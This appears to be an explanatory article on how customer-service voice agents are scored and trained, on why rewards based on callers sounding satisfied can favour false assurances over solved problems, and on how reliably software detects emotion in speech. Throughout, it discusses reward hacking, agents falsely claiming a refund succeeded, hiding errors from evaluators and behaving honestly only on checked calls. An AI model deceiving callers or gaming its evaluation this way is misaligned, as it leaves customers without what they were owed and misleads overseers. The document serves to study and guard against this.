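# Voice agents rewarded for satisfied-sounding customers instead of solved problems

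## How service calls are scored and how a score becomes a training reward

A voice agent is an AI system that talks with callers and can act on company records, for example by issuing a refund or changing a delivery address. Companies use voice agents for customer-service calls that human staff used to answer. They score those calls, and some of the scores depend on how the customer sounds, or reports feeling, at the end. Engineers may then train the agent to raise its score, or keep whichever version scores higher. Callers can sound satisfied while their problem remains unsolved, so it matters which score the engineers use and what evidence supports it.

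Suppose a customer calls for a refund on a new kettle that arrived broken. The voice agent finds the order, agrees that a refund is due and sends a request to the payment system, which returns an error. The agent can report the failure and offer to try again or transfer the call to a person. It can also falsely say "that's all taken care of." In that case the caller, who can't see the error, probably sounds relieved, says thank you and hangs up, then finds out a week or two later that no money has arrived.

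*Resolution* means the caller's problem is solved, whatever anyone says on the phone. *Verified success* is resolution that someone has confirmed from records or a fixed test. A *closing cue* is a phrase or tone that signals the call is ending well, such as the agent saying "that's all taken care of." A *hollow closure* is a call that ends with signs of relief or completion although the problem persists.

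### The parts of a voice agent

Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 guide to judging AI agents in contact centres, divides the agent's work into understanding, reasoning and responding. Speech recognition software first turns the caller's audio into text. A language model then reads the conversation so far, along with the rules of the business using the agent, and writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured request to another program to do something such as look up an order or refund an amount. The other program sends its result back to the language model. Finally, speech synthesis turns the written reply into a voice. Some systems merge the listening and speaking parts. *The empathic conversational AI toolkit*, a 2025 product page from the voice software company Hume AI, describes a single speech-language model that picks up emotion in the user's voice and generates a matching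 tone.

A call therefore leaves a record of the conversation, as audio and a transcript, and a log of tool calls and their results. In the refund call, the error appears only in the log, so anyone who scores the call from the conversation alone will find the assurance but miss the error. The transcript can also be inaccurate. Microsoft warns that speech recognition with 95% accuracy on clean test recordings often drops to 70% or below amid crying babies and traffic.

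### What each measure counts

The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, is the rating a customer gives a service contact in a survey afterwards, often from 1 to 5. Companies usually report the share of good ratings, and Microsoft puts the industry average at about 78%. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) counts 4 and 5 stars as satisfied for a chat agent at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, and notes that most conversations are never rated. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the transactional net promoter score, for chat agents at the digital bank Nubank. A survey after the contact asks customers how willing they are to recommend the company, and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Evidence is needed to show how closely any of these ratings follows whether the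 problem was solved, because customers answer from what they know at the time.

First-contact resolution is the share of customers whose issue the company fully resolves without a callback, transfer or follow-up. Microsoft gives an industry average of 70–75%. Companies measure the reverse, repeat contact, by searching their records for customers who returned about the same problem within a set number of days. Both measures require waiting, and both miss customers who give up or who dispute a charge with their bank instead of calling again.

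Containment is the share of calls that end without transfer to a human, and the phone system can report it as soon as the caller hangs up. But a contained call may leave the customer with no answer, as Nicole (2026) points out in *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI*. Her article quotes Ram Rajagopalan, who leads Zoom's AI products for customer service, as saying in a broadcast interview that many customers were measuring only containment as recently as 12 to 18 months earlier. Dmitry Timofeev, a product director at the voice-agent company Parloa, says in a sponsored interview with Willing (2026), *Why CX Leaders Should Stop Measuring Voice AI by Deflection Alone*, that an agent that hung up on every caller would keep all of them away from human staff.

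Detected satisfaction is a software estimate of how satisfied the customer sounds, based on voice, words or both. When Tech Brew (2025) tried Hume AI's voice interface, the screen labelled speech with perceived emotions such as "relief" and "confusion". Timofeev recommends tracking a caller's sentiment through the whole call and counts a change from angry to neutral as an improvement. The method is attractive because software can score every call at once, while a survey reaches only the few customers who answer it, though the software's estimates may not be accurate.

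The table applies each measure to the refund call, on the assumption that the agent gives the false assurance.

| Measure | Who or what supplies it | When | Likely result for the refund call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAT | The customer, in a survey | After the call, if at all | High, if the customer answers before checking the account |
| First-contact resolution | Contact records, sometimes a survey or a grader | After a waiting period | Resolved, unless the customer comes back |
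| Containment | The phone system's log | At hang-up | Contained |
| Repeat contact | Customer records | Days or weeks later | A repeat, if the customer calls again in time |
| Detected satisfaction | Software that analyses voice or words | During the call or just after | High |
| Verified success | Payment records or a fixed test | Whenever someone checks | Failure |

### A contact-centre rubric

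Contact centres have long graded calls against checklists. Human reviewers typically get through less than 5% of calls, and companies now use language models that can apply the checklist to every call. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested whether a model's verdict on a worker changes when only an irrelevant detail is different, such as the worker's name or earlier scores. Across 18 language models and 3,000 real transcripts, verdicts flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model.

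The study's appendix prints the grading questions, which come from criteria that contact centres use. For one item, "Customer Positive Experience", the grader considers tone, interaction quality and how the call closed, "regardless of whether the issue was resolved". The customer cues include "signs of satisfaction, relief, or gratitude", a neutral tone without objection, and no complaints. The grader answers yes if the customer had a positive or neutral experience and showed no dissatisfaction or rejection at the end.

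Leaving resolution out of this item makes some sense for human staff, since a worker who courteously explains that company policy forbids a refund should perhaps not lose marks for the policy. The rubric has a separate item for resolution, "Issue Resolution", which the researchers class as objective. It requires the agent to provide a resolution or full clarification by the end of the call, and the customer to acknowledge it with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". The grader is to focus on the closing of the call.

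The refund call would easily pass the first item, since the caller is relieved and doesn't complain. It would probably pass the second too, because the transcript shows an announced resolution followed by a thank-you, and the payment error appears only in the tool log, which a transcript grader doesn't receive. An agent that admitted the failure could fail both items. The rubric comes from grading human workers, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues do not indicate that anyone has trained a voice agent on it. Their graders also worked from text, so they could judge tone only from the words.

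*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) contains another scoring rule, for written exchanges between consumers and support agents or chatbots. Its prompt tells a language model to predict the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, giving most weight to how the customer feels at the end. A session that "opens angry but closes with genuine thanks" gets a 4 or 5. The prompt also asks for a separate estimate of satisfaction with the outcome, but that still reflects the customer's view, and the customer in the refund call believes the outcome is good.

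### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning is the method by which a score can alter the agent's behaviour directly. An introduction from O'Reilly describes the cycle. The model receives a prompt and generates a response, something grades the response, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that responses with high grades become more likely. The grade is the *reward*. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that raise

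$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

the average reward $r$ over situations $x$ and the responses $y$ that the model gives in them. Anything that $r$ leaves out has no direct effect on the adjustment.

Suppose the model produces two replies just after the payment error, and a grader that scores only the caller's reaction gives 5 to the false assurance and 2 to the honest report. Many training methods subtract the group's average, here 3.5, which leaves +1.5 for the false assurance and −1.5 for the honest report. The update makes above-average replies more likely and below-average replies less likely, whatever the grader measures, so here it favours the false assurance. If the grader also checked the payment log and gave 0 to any claim of a refund that never happened, the false assurance would score below average and the update would favour the honest report.

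People cannot grade every response that training requires, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, often about which of two responses is better, and train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* then grades the responses. *EchoChat* (2026), a research project on spoken conversation, includes a reward model of this type. It takes in the user's audio, an estimate of the user's emotional state and the agent's spoken reply, then scores the reply from 0 to 5 for empathy and 0 or 1 for whether the voice suits the user's state. Neither score measures how the user feels afterwards. The text agent in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) is rewarded for the user's next emotion, which comes from a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

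Rewards for service agents often add several terms together. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) gives equal weight to dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool calling, a rubric score and length, with a smaller weight for correct format and a penalty for invented content. That penalty could counter a false claim about a refund, but only if the grader can compare the claim with the tool's result. Satisfaction can also affect training without being a term in the reward. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a practice conversation stops when the simulated user is satisfied, refuses outright or reaches 15 rounds.

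### What companies report about their own agents

A company can use a satisfaction score as a training reward, to choose between finished versions or prompts, or to decide whether a version can be released. Only the training reward changes the model's weights. Repeatedly keeping the higher-scoring version still produces an agent optimized for the score, but choosing among a few dozen candidates is a much coarser process than making thousands of small adjustments.

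#### Training

Jiang and colleagues considered customer satisfaction as a reward for the Keeta agent but rejected it as "a poor training reward". Ratings are rare, arrive only at the end of a conversation, and can't be obtained from real customers for replayed or simulated decisions. They also depend on things the agent doesn't control, such as late couriers, the refund policy and the food. The team was equally wary of rewards from language-model graders, which a model in training can learn to exploit. Instead, the team finds the first wrong decision in a failed conversation and has another model write a correction. It then trains the agent to match a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction.

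VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent named Fin, had built reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", and that the training also taught the model to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, the new model at first handled English chat and email. The company's later page for Fin lists a lighter version for voice and a separate model that labels customers' feedback as positive or negative and detects when a conversation has ended. Intercom does not state whether the training reward uses those labels, so "resolution" may still depend on the customer's words, to a degree set by the company's definition.

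Hume AI has come closest to publicly claiming that it trains on emotion. Its 2025 product page describes the voice agent as "Optimized for user satisfaction through reinforcement learning for human expression", but doesn't specify the reward or the data. Publicity for the product's 2024 launch used similar wording. Digital Watch's *Hume AI unveils emotionally intelligent AI voice interface* described an agent that learns from "proxies of human happiness". In a more recent article, *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, Hume AI offers other developers a reward for emotional quality, based on human ratings of how an agent sounds and responds. The company says this reward must stay separate from the reward for completing the task, so that a model cannot "buy warmth score by abandoning the task".

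None of these company documents describes a production voice agent trained directly on the emotion that software detects in callers. Companies publish little about the rewards they use in training, so what they do in practice may differ.

#### Choosing between versions

Satisfaction's role is much better documented at Nubank, where Alcobaça and colleagues first test candidate agents on simulated customers, with made-up tool results, and then compare the promising ones on live traffic. They compare them on the recommendation survey and the self-service rate, which is the share of sessions in which users completed their case without asking for human support. After the team used simulated conversations to help revise one agent's prompt, the new agent scored 36.69 points higher on the survey than its predecessor, and its self-service rate was 4.9 percentage points higher. The team later screened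 29 configurations of open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose raised the self-service rate by another 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in the survey score.

These gains may well reflect better service, since the new agent also covered a broader range of requests. But a customer who believes a false assurance has no reason to ask for a person and little reason to give a low score, so both live measures can miss the problem. The same limitation applies to the 14-day trial in *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026), which reported higher user satisfaction and fewer handoffs to human staff for a new service agent. Intercom instead compares its models by "confirmed resolutions", and reports 8.6% more of them for the second version of its main model than for the first.

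#### Testing before release

Keeta puts a test of outcomes ahead of any satisfaction score. Each candidate model works through 559 simulated cases in which a refund exists only if the simulated business system executed one, whatever the agent tells the customer. To pass a case, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden behaviour and leave the business records in the right final state. Reporting an action that never took place counts as forbidden behaviour, so the false assurance in the refund call would fail. A language-model inspection then looks for other faults in the same conversations, and the two results form one score:

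$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\text{accuracy} + (100 - \text{fault rate})\,].$$

A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version on $S$. Because the formula averages two results, a candidate with slightly more failed cases could still pass if the inspection found fewer faults.

User satisfaction is the main measure in a later live comparison with GPT-5.4, the model that Keeta wanted to replace. A person must also approve the release. Keeta's first model passed 93.0% of the simulated cases but trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.6 percentage points in satisfaction. After five rounds of training, its fault rate had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, and its satisfaction was level with GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues track transfers to human staff only as a secondary signal, because they consider a suitable transfer a correct outcome.

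Keeta and Nubank both tested chat agents, which can show a customer a refund status on screen. A phone agent usually has only its voice, so the caller depends more on what the agent says. For phone agents, Timofeev recommends fixed checks alongside sentiment, such as whether the agent called the correct program and whether it completed the workflow. In the refund call, the agent called the correct program, so only the completion check would reveal the failure.

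## Why a reward for sounding satisfied can reduce the number of problems solved

Solving a problem usually pleases the caller, so a reward for detected satisfaction often favours an agent that solves problems. The reward fails on calls where the agent can please the caller more easily without solving the problem. In the refund call, the false assurance takes one sentence, while the real refund may need a second attempt or a transfer to a person. Economists studied the same conflict in workers' pay long before voice agents existed, and computer scientists have since worked out when it can arise in training.

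### Two policies for the same calls

In reinforcement learning, an agent's *policy* is the way it responds to each situation. This example compares two policies for one phone line, using invented figures. Both policies do equally well on the 70% of calls that are easy, solving 95% of the problems and leaving 90% of callers sounding satisfied. Something goes wrong on the other 30%, as in the refund call. Under a candid policy, the agent admits the trouble, then tries again or transfers the caller. It solves 80% of these problems, but only 40% of the callers sound satisfied. Under a soothing policy, the agent reassures the caller and ends the call. It solves only 10% of these problems, but 85% of the callers sound satisfied.

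| Calls | Candid: sounds satisfied | Candid: solved | Soothing: sounds satisfied | Soothing: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (70%) | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Hard (30%) | 40% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| All | 75% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 69.5% |

In every 1,000 calls, the soothing policy produces 135 more satisfied-sounding callers than the candid one but solves 210 fewer problems. A reward based only on how callers sound therefore favours the soothing policy. The two policies do equally well on easy calls, so both differences come from the hard calls, which make up less than a third of the total.

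### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

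In the economists' model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and effort has a cost to the worker. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can measure only some of them, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks, the worker puts some effort into both, and the employer can measure only the first, without error. The best rate of pay for the first task is then

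$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is positive when work on one task makes further work on the other more costly to the worker, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the second task rises. The employer should therefore pay less for the measured task if it draws effort away from a valuable unmeasured one, and the best rate can be zero or negative. If work on one task makes further work on the other less costly, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task.

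Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or advice. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the builder can shift effort freely, and that the builder will willingly do some work for a fixed fee. Under these assumptions, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's effort to finishing on time. In a contact centre, by contrast, courtesy is easier to measure than results, because software can score the caller's reaction to it on every call, while confirming a refund takes a separate check.

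A language model earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the economic result needs some translation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the worker's effort with limited computation. They assume that quality has several dimensions and that the evaluation covers only some of them. After training, the agent acts as if it gave dimension $i$ the weight

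$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the designer's own weight, $r_i$ is the weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the reward instead of the designer's aims. Uncovered dimensions get nothing from the reward, so the agent gives them less than the designer would want. Wang and Huang apply this to human raters who struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. Their model predicts that the agent will put too much into pleasing people.

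Their proof assumes that the dimensions compete for a fixed budget. Computation is hardly a constraint in the refund call, where either reply takes one sentence. But the agent can't give both replies, so pleasing the caller and reporting the truth still compete. They may not compete on other calls. An agent that listens carefully to a complaint is more likely to please the caller and to find the right fix, and a reward for satisfaction would encourage both.

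### Why a good correlation is not enough

Before using satisfaction as a reward, a company might check old call records to see whether satisfied-sounding callers had their problems solved. The economist Charles Goodhart gave a reason to distrust this kind of evidence. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the UK authorities' experience with a new approach to monetary management, adopted in 1971, as "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart offered "Goodhart's law", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". His later account, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), describes the law as a humorous throwaway line, but also recalls that relationships seemed to break down most severely for the measures that authorities had chosen as targets.

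A reward for sounding satisfied could fail in a similar way. In records of past calls, callers may sound relieved mainly because someone solved their problem. A newly trained agent can produce the same relief by falsely assuring callers that their problem is solved. If the earlier agent was candid, its records contain few false assurances, so there are few examples for learning to tell the two kinds of relief apart.

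The two policies show how little the old records reveal. Assume that within each type of call, sounding satisfied and having the problem solved are independent. Under the candid policy, 69.45% of all calls have both, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.6945 - 0.75 \times 0.905}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.905 \times 0.095}} \approx 0.12.$$

Sounding satisfied and having the problem solved are positively correlated because easy calls tend to produce both. The agent solved 92.6% of the problems when callers sounded satisfied and 84.2% when they didn't. After a switch to the soothing policy, these figures would fall to 70.5% and 61.7%. The correlation would still be positive, so a company that checked only for that could miss the harm even after it had happened.

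A stronger correlation than the weak 0.12 would not necessarily help. If we replace the independence assumption with the assumption that every caller who sounded satisfied under the candid policy had a solved problem, the correlation rises to about 0.56, but the candid policy still scores 75% and the soothing one 88.5%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a more extreme example with three possible responses. The first has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the second has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. Each appears 49% of the time. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4 but a reward of 0.64. Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across these responses, but the response with the highest reward is the worst.

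### When a proxy can be hacked

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_1) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2),$$

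where $J$ is a policy's average result. The candid and soothing policies are such a pair.

A reward can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom sometimes scores two plans equally when one is better, but it never ranks the worse plan higher. A reward for the attic alone can, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

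The general result is much stricter. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and an agent that can choose each action with any probability. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, except in the trivial case where every policy gets the same score. Otherwise, some mixture of actions can raise the proxy score while lowering the true result. If the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly, but satisfaction is still hackable if the list includes the candid and soothing policies.

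A proxy reward that can be hacked does not always cause harm, because training may never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this definition too restrictive for practical use. They start from a base policy, such as the agent before training, and require the proxy to correlate with the true goal across that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy produces a worse true result than the base policy does. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars meant to reduce commuting times were rewarded for average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps stopped completely. In all five settings they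 tested, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone made the true result worse.

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to penalize the new policy for departing from the base policy. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy. A weaker correlation $\rho$ calls for a larger penalty. At 0.12, the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is 0.99, and even at 0.88 it is still 0.47. In a test with a language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true goal. The base policy scored 16.37, unrestricted training reduced this to 9.16, and training with the best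 setting of a $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94.

For a voice agent, this protection depends on how the base policy behaves. If the base policy was trained to imitate staff who often gave false assurances, staying close to it would preserve the habit.

### What the caller cannot see

The example with two policies simply assumes that soothing works. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show how it can work when people judge an AI system from only part of what it did. In their model, a person compares two runs of the system, forms a belief about whatever was hidden, and tends to prefer the run that seems better. Training on these choices rewards a run $s$ for its apparent value,

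$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot\,|\,o(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,],$$

where $G$ is the true value of a run, $o(s)$ is what the person sees of it, and $B$ is the person's belief about what happened.

One of their examples is an AI system that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the evaluator must guess whether the system skipped the installation or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate that log fairly well, so training will favour hiding errors. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the incentive disappears. In small simulations, the system's behaviour changed at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

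Lang and colleagues then prove a more general result, assuming that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If no policy both looks best and is truly best, the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better while making people overestimate its results more. In *overjustification*, it makes people underestimate its results less, but gets worse results by doing so. For example, a voice agent might describe its efforts for so much of the call that it has no time left to finish the job.

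The caller in the refund call doesn't see the payment error, so their main evidence about the refund is what the agent says. Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which a system directly tells people how its actions turned out. Their result could still apply if the agent's words count as part of what happened and callers' beliefs about such words stay fixed, but callers may become more suspicious after an agent misleads them. In the model, the gap disappears for an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but someone who calls a company once a year has little chance to learn how often its assurances are false.

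A grader who reads only the transcript can't tell whether a refund went through either, if the agent uses the same words in both cases. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested a related problem with AI systems that agreed to follow an instruction to open files one at a time but often processed them in a single batch. Nine people who read only the text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the system had followed the instruction, although the tool log recorded what it had done.

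### Adding a reward for verified success

Suppose the company gives 1 point when the caller sounds satisfied and adds a bonus of $w$ when it verifies that the problem is solved. The candid policy then averages $0.75 + 0.905w$ and the soothing policy $0.885 + 0.695w$. The candid policy wins when

$$w > \frac{0.885 - 0.75}{0.905 - 0.695} \approx 0.64.$$

If the company can check only one call in ten, the average bonus falls to a tenth, so the weight on a checked call must exceed about 6.4. This assumes the company picks the calls at random and the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. Large, rare bonuses also make the reward vary more from call to call, so training needs more calls to reliably identify the better policy.

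The threshold of 0.64 holds only for these two policies. A subtler soothing policy could solve 60% of hard calls instead of 10% and still leave 85% of those callers sounding satisfied. It would solve 84.5% of all problems, only 6 percentage points fewer than the candid policy, and $w$ would have to exceed 2.25 for the candid policy to earn the higher reward. With a bonus of 1, the candid policy would earn more than the original soothing policy but less than the subtler one.

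Verification that a problem was solved must also come from outside the conversation. The contact-centre rubric's "Issue Resolution" item depends partly on the caller's thanks, so a bonus for passing it could become a second reward for a grateful reply.

Wang and Huang doubt that checks can keep up as agents gain more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair can fail in new ways, such as by passing the wrong order number from a search to a refund. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of possible failures it covers shrinks towards zero. Their count may overstate the difficulty for service calls, because Keeta's test of the final business records can catch many such failures without a separate check for every pair.

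### When the argument fails

In the two-policy example, the soothing policy earns the higher reward only if more than 40% of its callers on hard calls sound satisfied. If those callers sounded satisfied only when their problem was solved, that share could not exceed 10%, and the soothing policy would score at most 66% overall, against 75% for the candid policy.

Callers may also learn the outcome before they hang up, for instance from a text message confirming the refund. Suppose some callers on hard calls discover that the soothing agent has failed and stop sounding satisfied, while reactions to the candid agent stay the same because it has already told callers that their problem isn't solved. The reward stops favouring the soothing policy once about 59% of callers with unsolved problems find out during the call. The danger is therefore smaller for a password reset, which a caller can try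 at once, than for a refund that takes a week to arrive.

Weak optimization can also limit the harm. An agent may first learn behaviors that both please callers and help solve problems, such as asking clearer questions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward tends to go with real quality early in training. Stronger optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs where the proxy is unreliable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

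*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that strong optimization against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce quality as measured by a better standard. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when they generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Even a company that only chooses among a few agent versions can therefore pick one that soothes customers instead of solving their problems.

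Training can also go wrong with simple rewards. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal reasoning, a model rewarded for surface features of good answers used more citations and jargon and avoided firm conclusions. Its reward rose without a matching rise in correctness. The experiment used written legal answers, so it supports the general mechanism but does not estimate how often a voice agent would mislead callers.

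### A learned habit or an intention to deceive

These arguments hold even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone. If false assurances after a payment error earn high rewards, training makes them more likely, whether or not the model represents what the caller believes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly treats the gap between reward and quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the system being trained intends. Lang and colleagues call inflated results deceptive, but they use a definition based on "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" and note that other researchers also require intent.

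To show intent, researchers would need evidence that the agent recognized the refund had failed and chose its words because they would mislead the caller. If the agent gives false assurances out of simple habit, it would also give them on randomly checked calls, where the bonus for verified success can correct the habit. But if it could recognize checked calls, it might be honest on those and give false assurances on the rest. Even that pattern would not prove intent, because training could produce a habit that depends on the signs of a check. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents would also begin to make their own work harder to evaluate.

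## How well software can hear satisfaction and relief in a caller's voice

The two-policy example left out the difficulty of telling whether a caller sounds satisfied. On a real phone line, the reward would depend on an estimate from speech emotion recognition software. In that research field's main recent contest, the winning system agreed with human listeners on 43% of clips, which is far better than guessing but a long way from reliable.

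### From a recording to an emotion

The software first turns the recording into numbers. Older systems measured features that researchers chose by hand, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses. Most newer systems instead use a large network already trained on many hours of speech, often to transcribe it, and feed its internal activity to a small network that picks the emotion. Li, Zhao and colleagues observe in *EMO-RL* (2025) that this approach captures how people speak but neglects what their words mean. In their example, a listener infers anger when someone says "fed up" in a fast, loud, sharp voice. Many systems therefore analyse a transcript as well. Others use an audio language model, which takes in sound and answers questions about it in text.

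Software can describe the emotion in a voice with a label, such as "happy" or "angry", or with a position on continuous scales. *Valence* runs from negative to positive, and *arousal* from calm to active. A shouting caller has low valence and high arousal. A relieved caller probably has positive valence and falling arousal, so relief may be hard to tell apart from ordinary politeness on these scales.

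No instrument shows what a speaker felt, so researchers use human listeners' judgments as the ground truth. MSP-Podcast, a widely used collection from the University of Texas at Dallas, contains short clips of natural speech from podcasts. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains that each clip's emotion label is the listeners' majority vote, and its valence and arousal scores are the averages of their seven-point ratings.

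Listeners often disagree. Each of the 267,905 clips in the current version has at least five raters, and *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) finds high disagreement on 20% to 34% of them, depending on the part of the collection. Agreement also varies by emotion. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a pilot study with 65 patients and relatives, measured this with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Kappa was 0.76 for happy speech, 0.23 for anger and 0.08 for fear. If service calls are similar, listeners will agree about pleased callers more readily than about unhappy ones.

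Ratings also shift when listeners hear what came before. In *MSP-Conversation*, Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues (2026) had people listen to several minutes of talk and move a joystick to record how positive or active the speakers sounded at each moment. The researchers compared the ratings for 12,555 speaking turns with those from other listeners who had heard the same turns in isolation. The correlation was just 0.46 for valence (how positive) and 0.53 for arousal (how active). Using a joystick rather than a questionnaire may itself change the ratings, so context probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a company that scores only a caller's last few seconds could get a different result from one that scores the whole call, even with human listeners.

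### Accuracy on everyday speech

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that drew 93 research teams. In one task, software had to classify podcast clips as anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral. Relief and satisfaction were not among the options. The test had 400 clips in each category, so random guessing would get 12.5% right.

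The contest ranked systems by macro-F1. For a single emotion, $P$ is the share of the software's uses of that label that are correct, and $R$ is the share of that emotion's clips that the software finds. The two combine as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average across the emotions. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, won by combining 14 models, with a macro-F1 of 0.432 and the same accuracy, 43.2%. The best team in a similar contest a year earlier had reached only about 0.35, according to Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*. Progress has since slowed. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports 0.440 on the contest's test, from a system that finished training after the deadline.

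*Audio System One Model* (October 2026) compared a range of systems on MSP-Podcast clips. Its own model scored 0.383 from sound alone, and an earlier version that also received a transcript scored 0.402. General audio language models without special training did worse, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 0.311. The probabilities these models gave for each emotion fitted the listeners' votes less well than a constant answer based on how common each emotion was overall. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is a fairly small open-weight model, so larger ones may do better, but a company that asks a general model how satisfied a caller sounds should first check the answers against human listeners.

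A second contest task asked for positions on the scales. The measure was the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(x-y)^2]}{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2},$$

where $x$ is the software's estimate, $y$ is the listeners' average rating, the top of the fraction is the average squared gap between them, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. A perfect match gives 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if the software consistently rates everyone too high. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, won with 0.642 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. In their preliminary tests, adding the words to the sound raised the valence score from 0.700 to 0.733.

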